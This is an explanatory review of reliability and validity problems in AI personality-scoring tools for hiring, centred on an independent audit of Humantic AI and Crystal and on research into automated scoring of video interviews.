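Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, turned this reasoning into three assumptions that an outsider can test. A1 is that a score is stable across file types and other variations that have nothing to do with the job. A2 is that it is stable across input sources that the vendor treats as interchangeable, such as a resume and a LinkedIn profile. A3 is that the score for the same input is stable over time. The assumptions need different premises, and A3 covers two different tests:

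| Assumption | What differs between the two scores | What has to be true for them to agree |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | File format or another irrelevant detail | The software ignores the detail |
| A2 | Source | The person comes across similarly in both sources, and each contains enough evidence |
| A3, same input | Date of scoring | The software gives the same result each time |
| A3, newer input | Date and content of the input | The person has not changed, and the old and new inputs both contain enough evidence |

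A PDF and a plain-text copy of one resume contain the same words by the same person, so the trait and the evidence for it can't differ. If the two copies get different personality scores, the difference comes from how the software handles the files. Even someone who thinks personality changes weekly, or doesn't exist, should expect the two scores to match.

Some variations look irrelevant but aren't. If an employer asks for a PDF and an applicant sends a Word document, that might be a small sign of carelessness. This is presumably why Rhea and colleagues limit their claim about file formats to cases with no formatting instructions. Sloane and colleagues give a harder example from policing. They think a person's risk score should stay the same if their ZIP code changes, which is plausible if someone corrects a typing error, but less so if the person has moved across the country and left old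 friends behind.

Agreement across sources requires much more. If the accountant is careful only at work, accurate scores from her resume and her posts would differ. A2 therefore depends on how consistently a person behaves across situations, which Mischel and his critics disputed. It also depends on each source containing enough behaviour to judge.

Rhea and colleagues base A2 on "cross-situational consistency", which means agreement in behaviour to psychologists but agreement in scores in the audit. A person can have either without the other. Software that scored only the applicant's job title would produce the same score from a resume and a LinkedIn page, however differently the applicant behaved in the two settings. Someone who behaves the same everywhere could get two different scores because one source is nearly empty. The audit's correlations, whether low or high, are therefore not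 evidence for or against Mischel.

The two kinds of agreement should also be held to different standards. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods as different as possible, with a continuum between them. Comparing scores from two file formats falls at the reliability end, while comparing scores from two sources falls closer to validity, where agreement is harder to get. Rhea and colleagues require a correlation of at least 0.90 in both cases. That threshold is lenient for two files with identical words but demanding for different sources, since two people who rated the same 77-year-old in the Scottish study agreed at only 0.26 to 0.48. But A2 covers only sources that the vendor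 treats as interchangeable, and a vendor who lets employers make decisions about individuals on that basis has committed to meeting the demanding standard.

### Two kinds of agreement over time

As worded, A3 refers to the same input, but Rhea and colleagues also apply it to profiles that have changed. They distinguish algorithm-time, the date the software scores an input, from participant-time, the date the person produced it.

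Scoring a saved resume again tests only the software, because the file stays the same even if its author has changed. Rhea and colleagues describe A3 as a form of retest reliability, but in a retest the person normally answers again. Rescoring a saved resume is more like adding up the same answer sheet twice. If the scores differ, the software has changed or its results are partly random.

Scoring a newer profile also assumes that the person has not changed. In an example from Rhea and colleagues, employers make this assumption when they score old resumes on file and compare the results with new candidates' scores. Neither Humantic AI nor Crystal tells employers how long a score remains valid.

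Because of this extra assumption, 0.90 is a strict standard for a newer profile. In the model that fitted the German panel, people's true positions on the trait correlate at about 0.93 after nine months. If software measured the trait with 0.90 reliability on both dates, the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.84 (0.93 × 0.90). Even 0.95 reliability would give about 0.88. So real change in people could explain a result slightly under 0.90, but not one of 0.50.

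A newer profile is also scored later, so a software update could cause the difference in scores. An auditor can rule this out by saving a copy of the old profile and scoring both versions on the same day. Any remaining difference must come from the person's edits, unless the software gives random results. Many of those edits may have little to do with personality, since people mostly update LinkedIn when they change jobs.

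### Stable scores that measure nothing

If software gave every applicant 7 out of 10, an auditor who checked only how much each person's score changed between two tests would find no fault with it. But its reliability coefficient would be undefined, because a correlation exists only if scores vary. *Reliability Theory for Measurements with Variable Test Length* makes this condition explicit.

A stored score is harder to detect. Suppose software assigns each email address a random number the first time it appears and reuses that number afterward. Applicants would get different scores, and each applicant's score would stay the same across formats, sources and dates. The correlations would all be exactly 1, even though the software used no information about personality. Rhea and colleagues found something close to this in Humantic AI, which could return a stored profile for a resume that was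 blank except for an email address already on record. They had to remove such details from the resumes to test the software at all.

The more likely failure is that software consistently measures something other than the trait. If it marks people down for conscientiousness because English is their second language, it will mark them down every time. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that such bias can lower validity but doesn't lower reliability. If the bias affects some people more than others, it can even raise the reliability coefficient, because lasting differences between people's scores count as differences in their true scores. In this theory, a person's "true score" is only the average they would get over many repetitions, and it can differ from their actual level of the trait.

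Campbell and Fiske cited a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The peer ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82. They correlated at 0.74 with the peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test. The children apparently had a consistent general opinion of each classmate, which influenced their ratings of each trait.

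Agreement between two products may be no better as evidence. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS counts arrests as if they were crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, and the agreement would hide their shared flaw. Two personality products built from the same LinkedIn pages could likewise agree because they make the same mistakes.

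Making a test more reliable can make it less valid. *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* credits Gulliksen with discovering this in 1945. An extreme example is a yes-or-no test that asks ten times whether the applicant finishes chores right away. The ten answers will agree almost perfectly, but they sort applicants into only two groups. Answers to ten different questions would agree less but distinguish many more degrees of conscientiousness.

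### The limit that disagreement sets

Although stability can't establish that a score is valid, instability limits how valid it can be. The correlation between a score and the true score behind it is the square root of the score's reliability:

highest possible correlation with the trait = √reliability

A score with a reliability of 0.81 can correlate at most 0.90 with the trait, and one with a reliability of 0.25 at most 0.50. The limit is higher than the reliability because reliability is the correlation between two scores that both contain error, whereas the limit applies to the correlation between one such score and the true score, which has no error.

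For scores from two sources, the agreement between them can stand in for reliability. If the trait is the only thing the sources have in common, then

correlation between the sources = (correlation of source 1 with the trait) × (correlation of source 2 with the trait)

and if the sources are equally precise, both factors are the square root of the agreement. In the audit, Crystal's dominance scores from resumes and LinkedIn profiles correlated at 0.233. The square root is 0.48, so under these conditions neither source's score can correlate with the trait at more than 0.48, and the trait accounts for at most 23% of the differences between applicants' scores. The figure of 0.233 is also uncertain, as it comes from at most 89 people. By a rough calculation, its margin of error runs from about 0.03 to 0.42, which would put the limit anywhere between 0.16 and 0.65.

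The calculation requires each person to have the same true score on both tests, both tests to have the same amount of error, and the errors to be unrelated. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* sets out these conditions for any pair of tests. An auditor with only two sets of scores cannot check these conditions and has to assume them.

One source may be much better than the other. Correlations of 0.95 and 0.245 with the trait also multiply to 0.233, so the resume score could be excellent and the LinkedIn score nearly worthless, or the reverse. At least one of them must correlate with the trait at 0.48 or lower. A third source would help an auditor estimate each score's correlation with the trait. In an example from the same chapter, test 1 correlates at 0.72 with test 2 and at 0.63 with test 3, while tests 2 and 3 correlate at 0.56. The reliability of test 1 is then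 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, and its correlation with the trait is the square root of that, 0.90. The same method gives correlations with the trait of 0.80 for test 2 and 0.70 for test 3. With a fourth source, the auditor could also start to check whether all four measure the same thing.

The errors in the two scores are probably correlated too. Many applicants paste their resume summary into LinkedIn, and they write both to impress employers. The same flattering phrases raise both scores, so the scores agree more than they would if they reflected only the trait, and the true limit is lower than 0.48.

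The condition about true scores can fail in the opposite direction. Johnson (2025), in *Test Reliability and Correction for Attenuation*, an older paper with a recent online date, cites evidence that when two forms of a test each include some content the other lacks, they correlate less with each other but no less with other tests. If a resume mainly reflects how someone works and a LinkedIn page mainly reflects how they socialize, 0.48 limits how well the scores can measure what the two have in common. The resume score might measure conscientiousness at work much better than that.

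The kind of agreement that matters therefore depends on how an employer uses the scores. Lee and Harris point out that reliability depends on what counts as a repetition of the measurement, and that no single answer is correct for every purpose. For an employer who scores only resumes, a repetition is another copy or a later scoring of a resume, so the disagreement between resume and LinkedIn scores is irrelevant. An employer who accepts either source has to count a change of source as a repetition, so the low agreement between them matters.

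### Different sides of the same person

A vendor could argue that getting different results from a resume and a LinkedIn page is not a fault, because people behave differently in different settings. On this view, the two sources show different sides of a person, and software that found no difference would be missing something.

This idea has good precedents. Jacobs and Wallach compare measuring socioeconomic status by income alone with a measure that also counts wealth and education. A wealthy artist with a small income would score low on the first and high on the second, and investigating the gap would reveal what income leaves out. Campbell and Fiske make a similar point about questionnaires, where a habit of agreeing with every statement is a nuisance to some researchers but a trait worth measuring to others. Similarly, an employer hiring a salesperson might want to know about a candidate's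 talent for self-promotion on LinkedIn.

But noise also makes sources disagree, so the vendor has to show that the differences repeat. If a person's resume score is higher than their LinkedIn score this month, it should be higher by about the same amount next month. When the two kinds of score vary equally widely, the reliability of the difference between them is

(average reliability of the two scores − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

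If each source has a reliability of 0.90 and the two correlate at 0.233, the reliability of the difference between them is 0.87, and the vendor has found something consistent about people. If each has a reliability of only 0.50, the reliability of the difference is 0.35, and most of the apparent difference between a person's two scores is error. The vendor would still have to show that the consistent part reflects personality rather than the layout of a LinkedIn page.

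Even if a vendor can show all this, the reply seriously undermines its comparisons between candidates. Both Humantic AI and Crystal can rank candidates by a match score that comes from a resume for some people and a LinkedIn profile for others. If the two sources show different sides of a person, this is like ranking pupils by using one pupil's mark in mathematics and another's in history.

Moses lists the requirements for one score to replace another. The two tests must measure the same thing under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability, and it should not matter to test takers which one they get. Moses describes these as goals that no testing programme meets perfectly. But in its reply, the vendor gives up the most basic one, that the tests measure the same thing. The conditions also differ, because people write a resume for a particular job and a LinkedIn page for anyone who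 looks. And an applicant with a meticulous resume and a chatty LinkedIn page has good reason to care which one the employer uploads.

Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't solve the problem. It works if the difference between two measurements is the same for everyone. In a story from the history of astronomy that *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* repeats, Maskelyne dismissed an assistant whose timings of the stars did not match his own. Later researchers found that observers differ in consistent ways, and a consistent difference can be subtracted. If LinkedIn scores were one point too high for every applicant, a vendor could subtract the point. More generally, the vendor could convert LinkedIn scores so that they have the same average and spread as resume scores:

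converted score = resume average + (LinkedIn score − LinkedIn average) × resume SD ÷ LinkedIn SD

where SD is the standard deviation. An applicant two standard deviations above average on LinkedIn then counts as two above average on the resume scale. The two lists would look alike, but people's places on them would still correlate at 0.233.

The vendor could instead use each LinkedIn score to predict what the applicant would have scored from a resume. The best straight-line prediction multiplies the distance from the average by the correlation, so the same applicant, two standard deviations above average on LinkedIn, has a predicted resume score only 0.47 standard deviations above average (2 × 0.233). Nearly everyone with a LinkedIn score would have a predicted score close to the average, so an employer who kept the top 25 would choose almost entirely from the people who had sent resumes.

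A vendor who accepts the reply could compare applicants only with others scored from the same source, and tell employers which side of a person that source shows. The vendor would then lose the convenience of scoring whatever material an employer already has. The vendor could instead combine several sources for every applicant, but many applicants don't have them all. Of the 94 audit participants, 92 supplied a LinkedIn address and 89 a resume, but only 32 a public Twitter account.

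## An audit of two tools that score resumes and profiles

In November 2020, Rhea and colleagues bought ordinary subscriptions to Humantic AI and Crystal for about $3,000 in total. Over the next ten months, they used both products to score the same people repeatedly, changing the file format, the source or the date. They had no access to the models or the training data, so they could only compare the scores. Their results apply to the products as they were in 2020 and 2021, and both companies have changed their products since.

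The audit covered Humantic AI and Crystal because both return numeric scores, accept text that is easy to alter and take more than one kind of input. Both also seemed to be widely used. Humantic AI listed Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as customers, and Crystal claimed 90% of Fortune 500 companies as customers, but neither separated customers using its product for hiring from those using it for other purposes, such as sales.

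A week into the work, Humantic AI noticed the audit and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, which meant giving up a possible look at the model. They have no reason to think the company changed its software in response to the audit, but they can't rule it out.

### Students, resumes and thresholds

The 94 participants were graduate students in data science, engineering and mathematical sciences at New York University, with an average age of 26. They provided their materials and received their personality profiles in return. The audit did not include a personality questionnaire, so it can show that two scores for a person disagree, but not which is closer to the truth.

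Besides each original resume, the researchers prepared a PDF, a plain-text copy, and PDF and Word copies without names, contact details or links. For one more version, they added the student's LinkedIn address to the top of the stripped PDF. They then compared two sets of scores at a time, keeping everything else the same where they could.

Their main measure was a rank correlation, which uses people's places in the list instead of their scores:

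rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in place) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of people. If five applicants keep their order except that the first and second swap places, the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.90. This happens to be Nunnally and Bernstein's bare minimum for decisions about individuals. In a larger group with scores on a bell curve, a correlation of 0.90 means that about 86% of pairs keep their order, and their desirable standard of 0.95 means about 90%. Rhea and colleagues judged the correlations against these two thresholds and not by statistical significance. With 89 people, even a correlation of 0.25 is significantly above zero, and it would be useless for choosing between applicants.

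A correlation doesn't change when everyone's score shifts by the same amount, so the researchers also tested whether scores tended to be higher in one version than in the other. They ran 20 tests on Crystal, enough to expect one false alarm at the usual cut-off of 0.05, so they divided that by 20 to get 0.0025. For Humantic AI, with 99 tests, the cut-off was about 0.0005. They also applied a more lenient correction and found some further shifts.

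The ranges below run from the least stable trait to the most stable. Crystal's ranges cover the four DiSC traits, and Humantic AI's cover those and the Big Five.

| What differed between the two scores | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the resume | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Nothing, scored twice in a row | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Date of scoring, 31 days apart | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
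| Resume or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| LinkedIn address added to the resume | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months apart | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.22 to 0.77 |
| Twitter account, 7 to 9 months apart | Not applicable | 1.00 |

### The same words in another file

Crystal's scores from a PDF and from a plain-text copy of the same resume correlated at 0.82 for dominance, 0.83 for influence, 0.91 for conscientiousness and 0.92 for steadiness. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for dominance runs from 0.73 to 0.89, which is entirely below the minimum. The true correlation for steadiness could be above or below the minimum.

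Although steadiness did best, some students' steadiness scores changed drastically. Crystal gave many students steadiness scores between 20 and 30 and many between 55 and 65, but none between 40 and 50, so a small difference in the input could move a student from one group to the other. Two students scored about 30 from plain text and about 60 from the PDF, and two others had the reverse. A recruiter who required a score of 50 would have accepted or rejected these four students depending on the file format. Conscientiousness scores showed similar jumps.

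Neither of the audit's main measures is good at detecting large changes in a few people's scores. Four large jumps among 89 people still leave a high correlation, and two jumps up and two down leave the typical score unchanged. The median for each of Crystal's traits hardly changed in any comparison.

Crystal also scored the two formats months apart, the PDFs between November and mid-January and the plain text around the start of April. Rhea and colleagues assume that no software update came in between, because Crystal gave identical scores to the same plain text a month later. That check doesn't rule out an update before the April run. But whether the format or an update caused the disagreement, the applicant and the words were the same, so it counts against the software regardless of how stable personality is.

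Humantic AI passed its format test easily, with correlations of at least 0.98 between its scores for PDF and Word files processed within minutes of each other. The test differed slightly from Crystal's. As Rhea and colleagues explain, Humantic AI accepted PDF and Word files, while Crystal accepted PDF and plain text, and a Word file keeps much of the layout that plain text loses.

### The same file a month later

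Crystal gave each plain-text resume exactly the same scores whether the researchers submitted it twice in a row or 31 days apart. Humantic AI changed the scores of three people even when it received identical files back to back. The changes were tiny, but they mean the software was either partly random or adjusted itself after each resume it processed. Someone checking why an applicant got a particular score may therefore be unable to reproduce it.

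After 31 days, Humantic AI's correlations were still above 0.95 for every trait. Among the 33 students whose first language wasn't English, they were lower for extraversion (0.93) and dominance (0.95), mainly because two people's scores had changed a lot.

The audit's summary nevertheless marks Humantic AI as failing this comparison, because median openness shifted by a statistically detectable amount, from 6.15 to 6.13 on a scale of 0 to 10. An employer wouldn't notice this difference, so it seems fairer to count the result as a pass.

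### A resume or a LinkedIn page

Crystal's scores for the same person from a PDF resume and a LinkedIn profile correlated at 0.23 for dominance, 0.36 for conscientiousness, 0.51 for steadiness and 0.53 for influence. If scores followed a bell curve, then of two students picked at random, the one with the higher dominance score from the resume would have about a 58% chance of also having the higher one from LinkedIn. Of the comparisons between sources, this one best isolates the effect of the source, because Crystal scored both documents on the same day, within two weeks of the student providing the resume. A software update or a change in the person is therefore not a plausible explanation for the differences.

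Crystal's influence scores probably tended to be higher from one source than from the other. Rhea and colleagues write that Crystal's scores showed no significant shift between sources, but their test for influence gave a p-value of 0.0012, below their strict cut-off of 0.0025.

Humantic AI did worse. Its scores from stripped resumes correlated with its scores from LinkedIn profiles at 0.09 for dominance, 0.12 for extraversion and 0.16 for Big Five conscientiousness, and no trait's correlation exceeded 0.39. Median extraversion was also higher from LinkedIn (6.44) than from resumes (4.06), while median dominance was lower (4.85 versus 6.85). A recruiter using these scores to find outgoing people in a mixture of resumes and LinkedIn profiles would have picked mostly from the LinkedIn profiles.

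The researchers had scored the LinkedIn profiles some months before these resumes, so a software update might explain part of the disagreement. When they instead used the original resumes, scored over the same period as the profiles, the correlations rose to between 0.18 and 0.71. But 57 of those 84 resumes mentioned the student's LinkedIn page, and Humantic AI apparently took information from it, so those resume scores were partly based on LinkedIn too. Among the 27 students whose resumes didn't mention LinkedIn, the correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.30. With so few people, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

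Humantic AI could score the Twitter accounts of only about 20 students, but their Twitter and LinkedIn scores differed noticeably. Their median agreeableness was 6.32 on LinkedIn and 3.32 on Twitter, and their median emotional stability was 4.86 on LinkedIn and 7.97 on Twitter. Only one of the nine correlations between the two sources was positive, at 0.02.

The audit doesn't include repeated scores from each source under comparable conditions, so we can't determine whether such gaps are noise or whether the sources reflect different aspects of the same person. Either way, the low correlations undermine products that rank applicants from different sources against each other.

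They are also hard to reconcile with Humantic AI's advertised accuracy of at least 80%. In a later post, the company's founder points out that two instruments that are each 80% accurate will give the same result only 64% of the time (0.80 × 0.80). If an accurate score is exactly right and an inaccurate one is unrelated to the person, scores from two such sources should correlate at about 0.64, well above any correlation in the comparison with stripped resumes. Under the same assumption, a correlation of 0.09 would correspond to an accuracy of about 30% from each source. This calculation is rough because the company hasn't explained what it counts as accurate, and a looser definition would allow more disagreement.

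### An email address that brings its own score

The researchers discovered by accident that Humantic AI could produce scores without using the resume's contents. While processing the first submissions, they noticed that students whose resumes included a LinkedIn address often got identical scores from their resume and their LinkedIn profile. To find out why, they ran tests with their own accounts and some invented email addresses. They submitted a resume containing an email address and a LinkedIn address, and then a PDF that was blank except for the email address. For the blank PDF, the tool returned the same personality scores, along with a name, photograph and job history that appeared only on LinkedIn.

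Humantic AI had apparently stored a link between the email address and the LinkedIn profile, and it used the link whenever a new resume contained that address, no matter how different the resume was. It also gave these profiles a confidence score of 100%.

After creating a link, the researchers also changed the scores for the linked LinkedIn profile by submitting a resume containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". Anyone who knew an applicant's email address might have been able to tamper with the applicant's scores in the same way.

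When one student listed contact details for referees, Humantic AI linked a referee's email address to the student's LinkedIn profile without checking whose address it was. If that referee had later applied for a job with an employer that used Humantic AI, the employer might have received the student's personality results. In a test with celebrities' Twitter accounts, the software linked a pop star to a software engineer of the same name.

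The company's website offered an opt-out form, but after the researchers entered participants' details, the old scores stayed on the dashboard and a new account could still produce scores for those participants. Humantic AI also created profiles from LinkedIn pages that their owners had deactivated.

The link explains why adding a LinkedIn address to a resume changed Humantic AI's scores so much. Scores for otherwise identical resumes with and without the address correlated at only 0.08 for extraversion. The highest correlation was 0.69, for the DiSC trait that Humantic AI calls calculativeness. Adding the address raised median extraversion from 4.14 to 6.38, close to the LinkedIn median of 6.44.

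Rhea and colleagues write in their main text that about four months separated these two sets of scores, and they caution that the delay may have contributed to the difference. But their list of dates and an appendix both give a gap of about two weeks. The researchers scored the stripped resumes in late March and again in late April, and the versions with the LinkedIn address in between, on 9 to 11 April. The two rounds of scores for the stripped resumes correlated at 0.96 or more. A software update could explain the difference only if it had been made and then reversed within a month, so the added address is almost certainly the cause.

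For the Big Five, the resume's scores with the address were closer to the LinkedIn scores from months before than to its scores without the address. For three of the four DiSC traits, they were closer to the scores without the address. The software may therefore have mixed the two sources for at least some traits, rather than replacing one with the other.

This also limits what Humantic AI's good results show, because its scores were consistent across formats and over a month on resumes without names, email addresses or links, and real applicants don't send resumes like that.

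### LinkedIn profiles after seven to ten months

For the longest comparison, the researchers scored the students' LinkedIn pages again in the late summer of 2021. They used LinkedIn because people update their pages anyway, whereas Rhea and colleagues would have had to go back to the participants for new resumes. All the correlations fell short of 0.90:

| Trait | Crystal, after 8 to 10 months | Humantic AI, after 7 to 9 months |
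|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Influence | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Steadiness | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| DiSC conscientiousness (calculativeness) | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Openness | Not scored | 0.69 |
| Big Five conscientiousness | Not scored | 0.69 |
| Extraversion | Not scored | 0.73 |
| Agreeableness | Not scored | 0.75 |
| Emotional stability | Not scored | 0.77 |

These figures are much harder to interpret than the others because the audit can't separate three possible explanations. Some students had edited their pages, the companies may have updated their software, and a few students may really have changed.

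A correlation below 0.90 also matters less here than it does for two copies of a file, because personality questionnaires often fall below 0.90 too. The lowest Big Five correlation over a single semester was 0.54, Roberts and DelVecchio's one-year average was 0.55, and the Geneva medical students averaged about 0.68 over three years. Under the model that fitted the German panel, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80 would have a correlation of about 0.74 after nine months (0.93 × 0.80).

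Crystal's four traits average 0.72 and Humantic AI's Big Five traits 0.73, so most of these scores were about as stable as those from a mediocre questionnaire. Humantic AI's DiSC scores average only 0.47, and the figure for dominance is lower than any of the questionnaire figures above, though none of those comes from a DiSC questionnaire. Although his product uses DiSC, the founder of Humantic AI writes that DiSC tests have "high test-retest reliability, but low validity" and gives no numbers for either.

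The comparison also favors the software, because someone who takes a questionnaire twice has to answer every question again, while a LinkedIn page still contains most of last year's text. A student who edited nothing should have got nearly the same score the second time unless the software had changed. If there were many such students, the two scores of those who did edit their pages must have agreed less closely than the averages suggest.

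They probably edited their work history. Crystal now publishes some of the signals behind its predictions, and many of them are job titles and skills. "Therapist" adds 13.23 to steadiness, "President" adds 13.14 to dominance, and the skill "Virtualization" adds 20.53 to dominance, in units that Crystal doesn't explain on the page. Some unrelated signals have identical values, such as 28.97 on conscientiousness for both "Publicist" and "Import/Export", which raises doubts about how many people each number is based on. If the 2021 version worked in a similar way, a student's dominance score could have risen after they added an internship to their profile.

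Humantic AI's median score for Big Five conscientiousness rose from 5.72 to 6.17 in the nine months between the two dates. New entries on people's profiles or a change in the software are more likely explanations than a change in personality. People in their twenties tend to become more conscientious, but far too slowly for a sample of 88 to show such a clear rise in that time.

Humantic AI gave all 21 Twitter accounts exactly the same scores after seven to nine months, which counts as a pass in the audit. But it sometimes scored the same resume differently within minutes, so it seems unlikely that it analyzed the accounts again and reached identical results for every person on every trait. It probably returned stored profiles, or at least didn't use any newer tweets.

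### Who and what the audit leaves out

The sample of 94 students was small, and the smaller comparisons used only about 20 people. The students were also similar in age, education and field, which tends to lower correlations. In a pool that included nurses, salespeople and programmers, scores from resumes and LinkedIn pages would probably agree better, if only because both sources reveal a person's occupation. Rhea and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow group because recruiters usually compare applicants with similar backgrounds. That is a good reason, but the audit doesn't show how the tools would have performed with other kinds of applicants.

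The audit also left out people who received no score. Humantic AI rejected 11 of the 32 Twitter accounts as "thin" and returned nothing for a few LinkedIn profiles. If the remaining people had fuller profiles, their scores may have agreed more closely than scores for the whole group would have. A missing score could be worse for an applicant than an unstable one if the recruiter only looks at a ranked list.

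The researchers didn't test the match scores that employers see, because they didn't know how employers define an ideal candidate. They also left out the written personality descriptions, which may influence recruiters more than the numbers do. As a result, the audit can't show whether any applicant would have lost an interview.

Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither product can be considered a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. The evidence for that conclusion is strong for an employer who mixed resumes with LinkedIn pages. An employer who used only plain-text resumes in Crystal and scored them all within a month would have had perfectly repeatable scores, but the audit gives no reason to think those scores measured personality.

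### What the two companies offer now

Humantic AI now presents itself mainly as a tool for salespeople. Its founder says it tries to predict what someone is like as a buyer, because behaviour "changes significantly with the context". This is close to Mischel's position, and it is a reason not to use the scores for hiring, since employers want to know what someone is like as an employee. According to the post, readers can expect an accuracy of 80% to 85%, and the software used to score some people slightly too high on steadiness, which the company fixed by August 2024. Steadiness scores from before the fix may therefore not be comparable with later ones.

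*Draft:Humantic AI*, a draft article that Wikipedia's editors rejected in 2026, places the move from hiring to sales in April 2021, in the middle of the audit. It also mentions a study by Tom Janz that found the product's predictions more accurate than questionnaires. The editors considered the draft promotional and poorly sourced, so it is weak evidence for either claim.

Crystal has raised the accuracy it advertises for its predictions from 80% to about 85%, and it claims about 95% when the person has taken its assessment. It bases the prediction figure on people's reports about themselves and their peers. It doesn't say how well its scores agree across sources or dates, which the audit measured.

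Crystal's product for recruiters has changed more. In its *Hiring dashboard*, candidates complete an assessment and the product turns their answers into questions for the interviewer, "without reducing candidates to a score". Another hiring page advertises "Insights, not scores", but also a comparison of each candidate with the behaviour the employer wants for the role. Crystal's *Trust Center* states that the system does not rank or score people or make employment decisions. If employers use the product as these pages describe, the audit's comparisons of files and sources no longer apply to it, and the evidence on questionnaires matters more.

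Crystal still sells personality predictions through its *Personality API*, which supplies profiles to AI agents that write to people on a company's behalf. An agent can look someone up by email address, LinkedIn address, or name and employer. The audit found no stored email links in Crystal, but a lookup by name and employer could still return the wrong person's profile if two colleagues share a name.

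## Scores from interviews, online language, faces and language models

The audit couldn't show whether any of Humantic AI's or Crystal's scores were accurate. Researchers who build their own scoring software can usually check accuracy, because building it requires people whose traits have already been rated. Some have also tested whether scores stay the same when people answer again, answer different questions or are scored by a different model.

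### How software learns to score a trait

A developer first turns each recording or text into numbers, called features. One feature might be how many words an applicant speaks, another how loudly, a third how often the word "help" comes up. A simple model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

predicted score = starting value + weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

The developer starts with people whose traits someone has rated. A computer then finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to those ratings, which are called the target. With hundreds of features and only a few hundred people, some weights will fit chance patterns in the sample. Developers therefore penalize large weights and test the finished model on people whose data they did not use to fit it.

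Automated personality tests are built to predict either people's questionnaire answers about themselves or observers' ratings of them. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) reports both for the same recorded interviews. Self-reports and interviewers' ratings correlated at 0.33 for extraversion, 0.30 for agreeableness, 0.20 for emotional stability, 0.15 for openness and 0.09 for conscientiousness. Software that perfectly reproduced the interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness would therefore predict almost nothing about how conscientious applicants consider themselves.

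The stability of a score therefore depends on whether the model was trained to predict observers' ratings or self-reports. A model trained on observers' ratings predicts the impression someone makes in a recording, so its scores can be no more stable than that impression, which may change if the applicant is tired or has to answer an awkward question. Self-reports draw on years of experience in many settings, so they are a more stable target, but a few minutes of video may contain little evidence of what people would say about themselves.

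Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can work without this training. The developer gives the model a description of each trait and the applicant's words, and the model returns a rating. Researchers still need self-reports or observers' ratings to check whether the model's ratings are accurate.

### Recorded interviews

Most early work on video used observers' ratings, often of clips from YouTube. *Assessing personality traits and interview performance from asynchronous video interviews* (2025) criticizes such social media datasets for poor validity and instead offers 3,876 videos from 646 people in a simulated job application. Hickman and colleagues had already used interviews, recording 324 online workers and two groups of students, of 432 and 317 people, and asking each group different questions. At least three trained raters watched each recording. The software measured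 what people said, how their voices sounded and how their faces and heads moved.

When tested on people from the same group who were left out of training, models trained on the interviewers' ratings made predictions that correlated with those ratings at 0.40 on average. For models trained on self-reports, the average correlation with self-reports was 0.12. Interviewers' ratings of extraversion were the easiest to predict (0.65). Self-reported conscientiousness, the trait employers most want to know about, was the hardest (0.01).

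Hickman and colleagues compare these figures with the agreement between pairs of raters, which averaged 0.46 among the online workers. This comparison favors the software, because its scores were checked against the average of several raters, which is more reliable than one rater's score. By a rough calculation, a fourth rater would have correlated at about 0.57 with the average of the other three. The software's average correlation in that group was 0.41, and it clearly did as well as an extra human rater on only one of the five traits, extraversion.

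A further 99 students did the same interview twice, 16 days apart on average. Their personalities can hardly have changed in that time. The researchers compared each student's scores from the two interviews, first using the same model for both and then using a different model for each. The models for a given trait differed only in their training data, which came from different groups of people who had answered different sets of questions.

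| Trait | Trained on interviewers' ratings: same model | Different models | Trained on self-reports: same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Agreeableness | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Emotional stability | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.29 |

The choice of model hardly affects scores for extraversion as interviewers see it. It matters a great deal for most other traits, and two models trained on self-reports ranked the students in nearly unrelated orders. The scores for self-reported emotional stability were stable, at 0.76, but didn't measure the trait. In new groups, those models' scores correlated with people's own reports of emotional stability at only about 0.10. The scores must reflect something else that lasts for two weeks, perhaps a quality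 of the voice.

Even 0.70 is modest compared with a questionnaire cited by Hickman and colleagues, whose retest correlations over six years ran from 0.63 to 0.83. Human interviewers' ratings were less consistent than either, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.35 between interviews a year apart. One reason is that people talk about different events the second time. An earlier version of the software, which counted broad categories of words rather than individual words and phrases, gave somewhat steadier scores, probably because people change their words more than their themes.

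Some vendors train a model on one set of questions and then let each employer write its own. Hickman and colleagues also tested this, by applying each group's models to the other groups. Average agreement with interviewers' ratings fell only from 0.40 to 0.37. Extraversion stayed at 0.64, and one conscientiousness model improved from 0.41 to 0.52. Agreeableness fell most, with two models dropping from above 0.40 to 0.28. Agreement was already low for the models trained on self-reports, and it fell to about 0.08.

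Among the 432 students, the interviewer-trained conscientiousness scores from the other groups' models also correlated with high school grades, at 0.11 and 0.21. The correlation was 0.09 for the interviewers' own ratings and 0.22 for the students' self-reports. This is the strongest evidence for recorded interviews, but it comes from practice interviews, in which no job was at stake.

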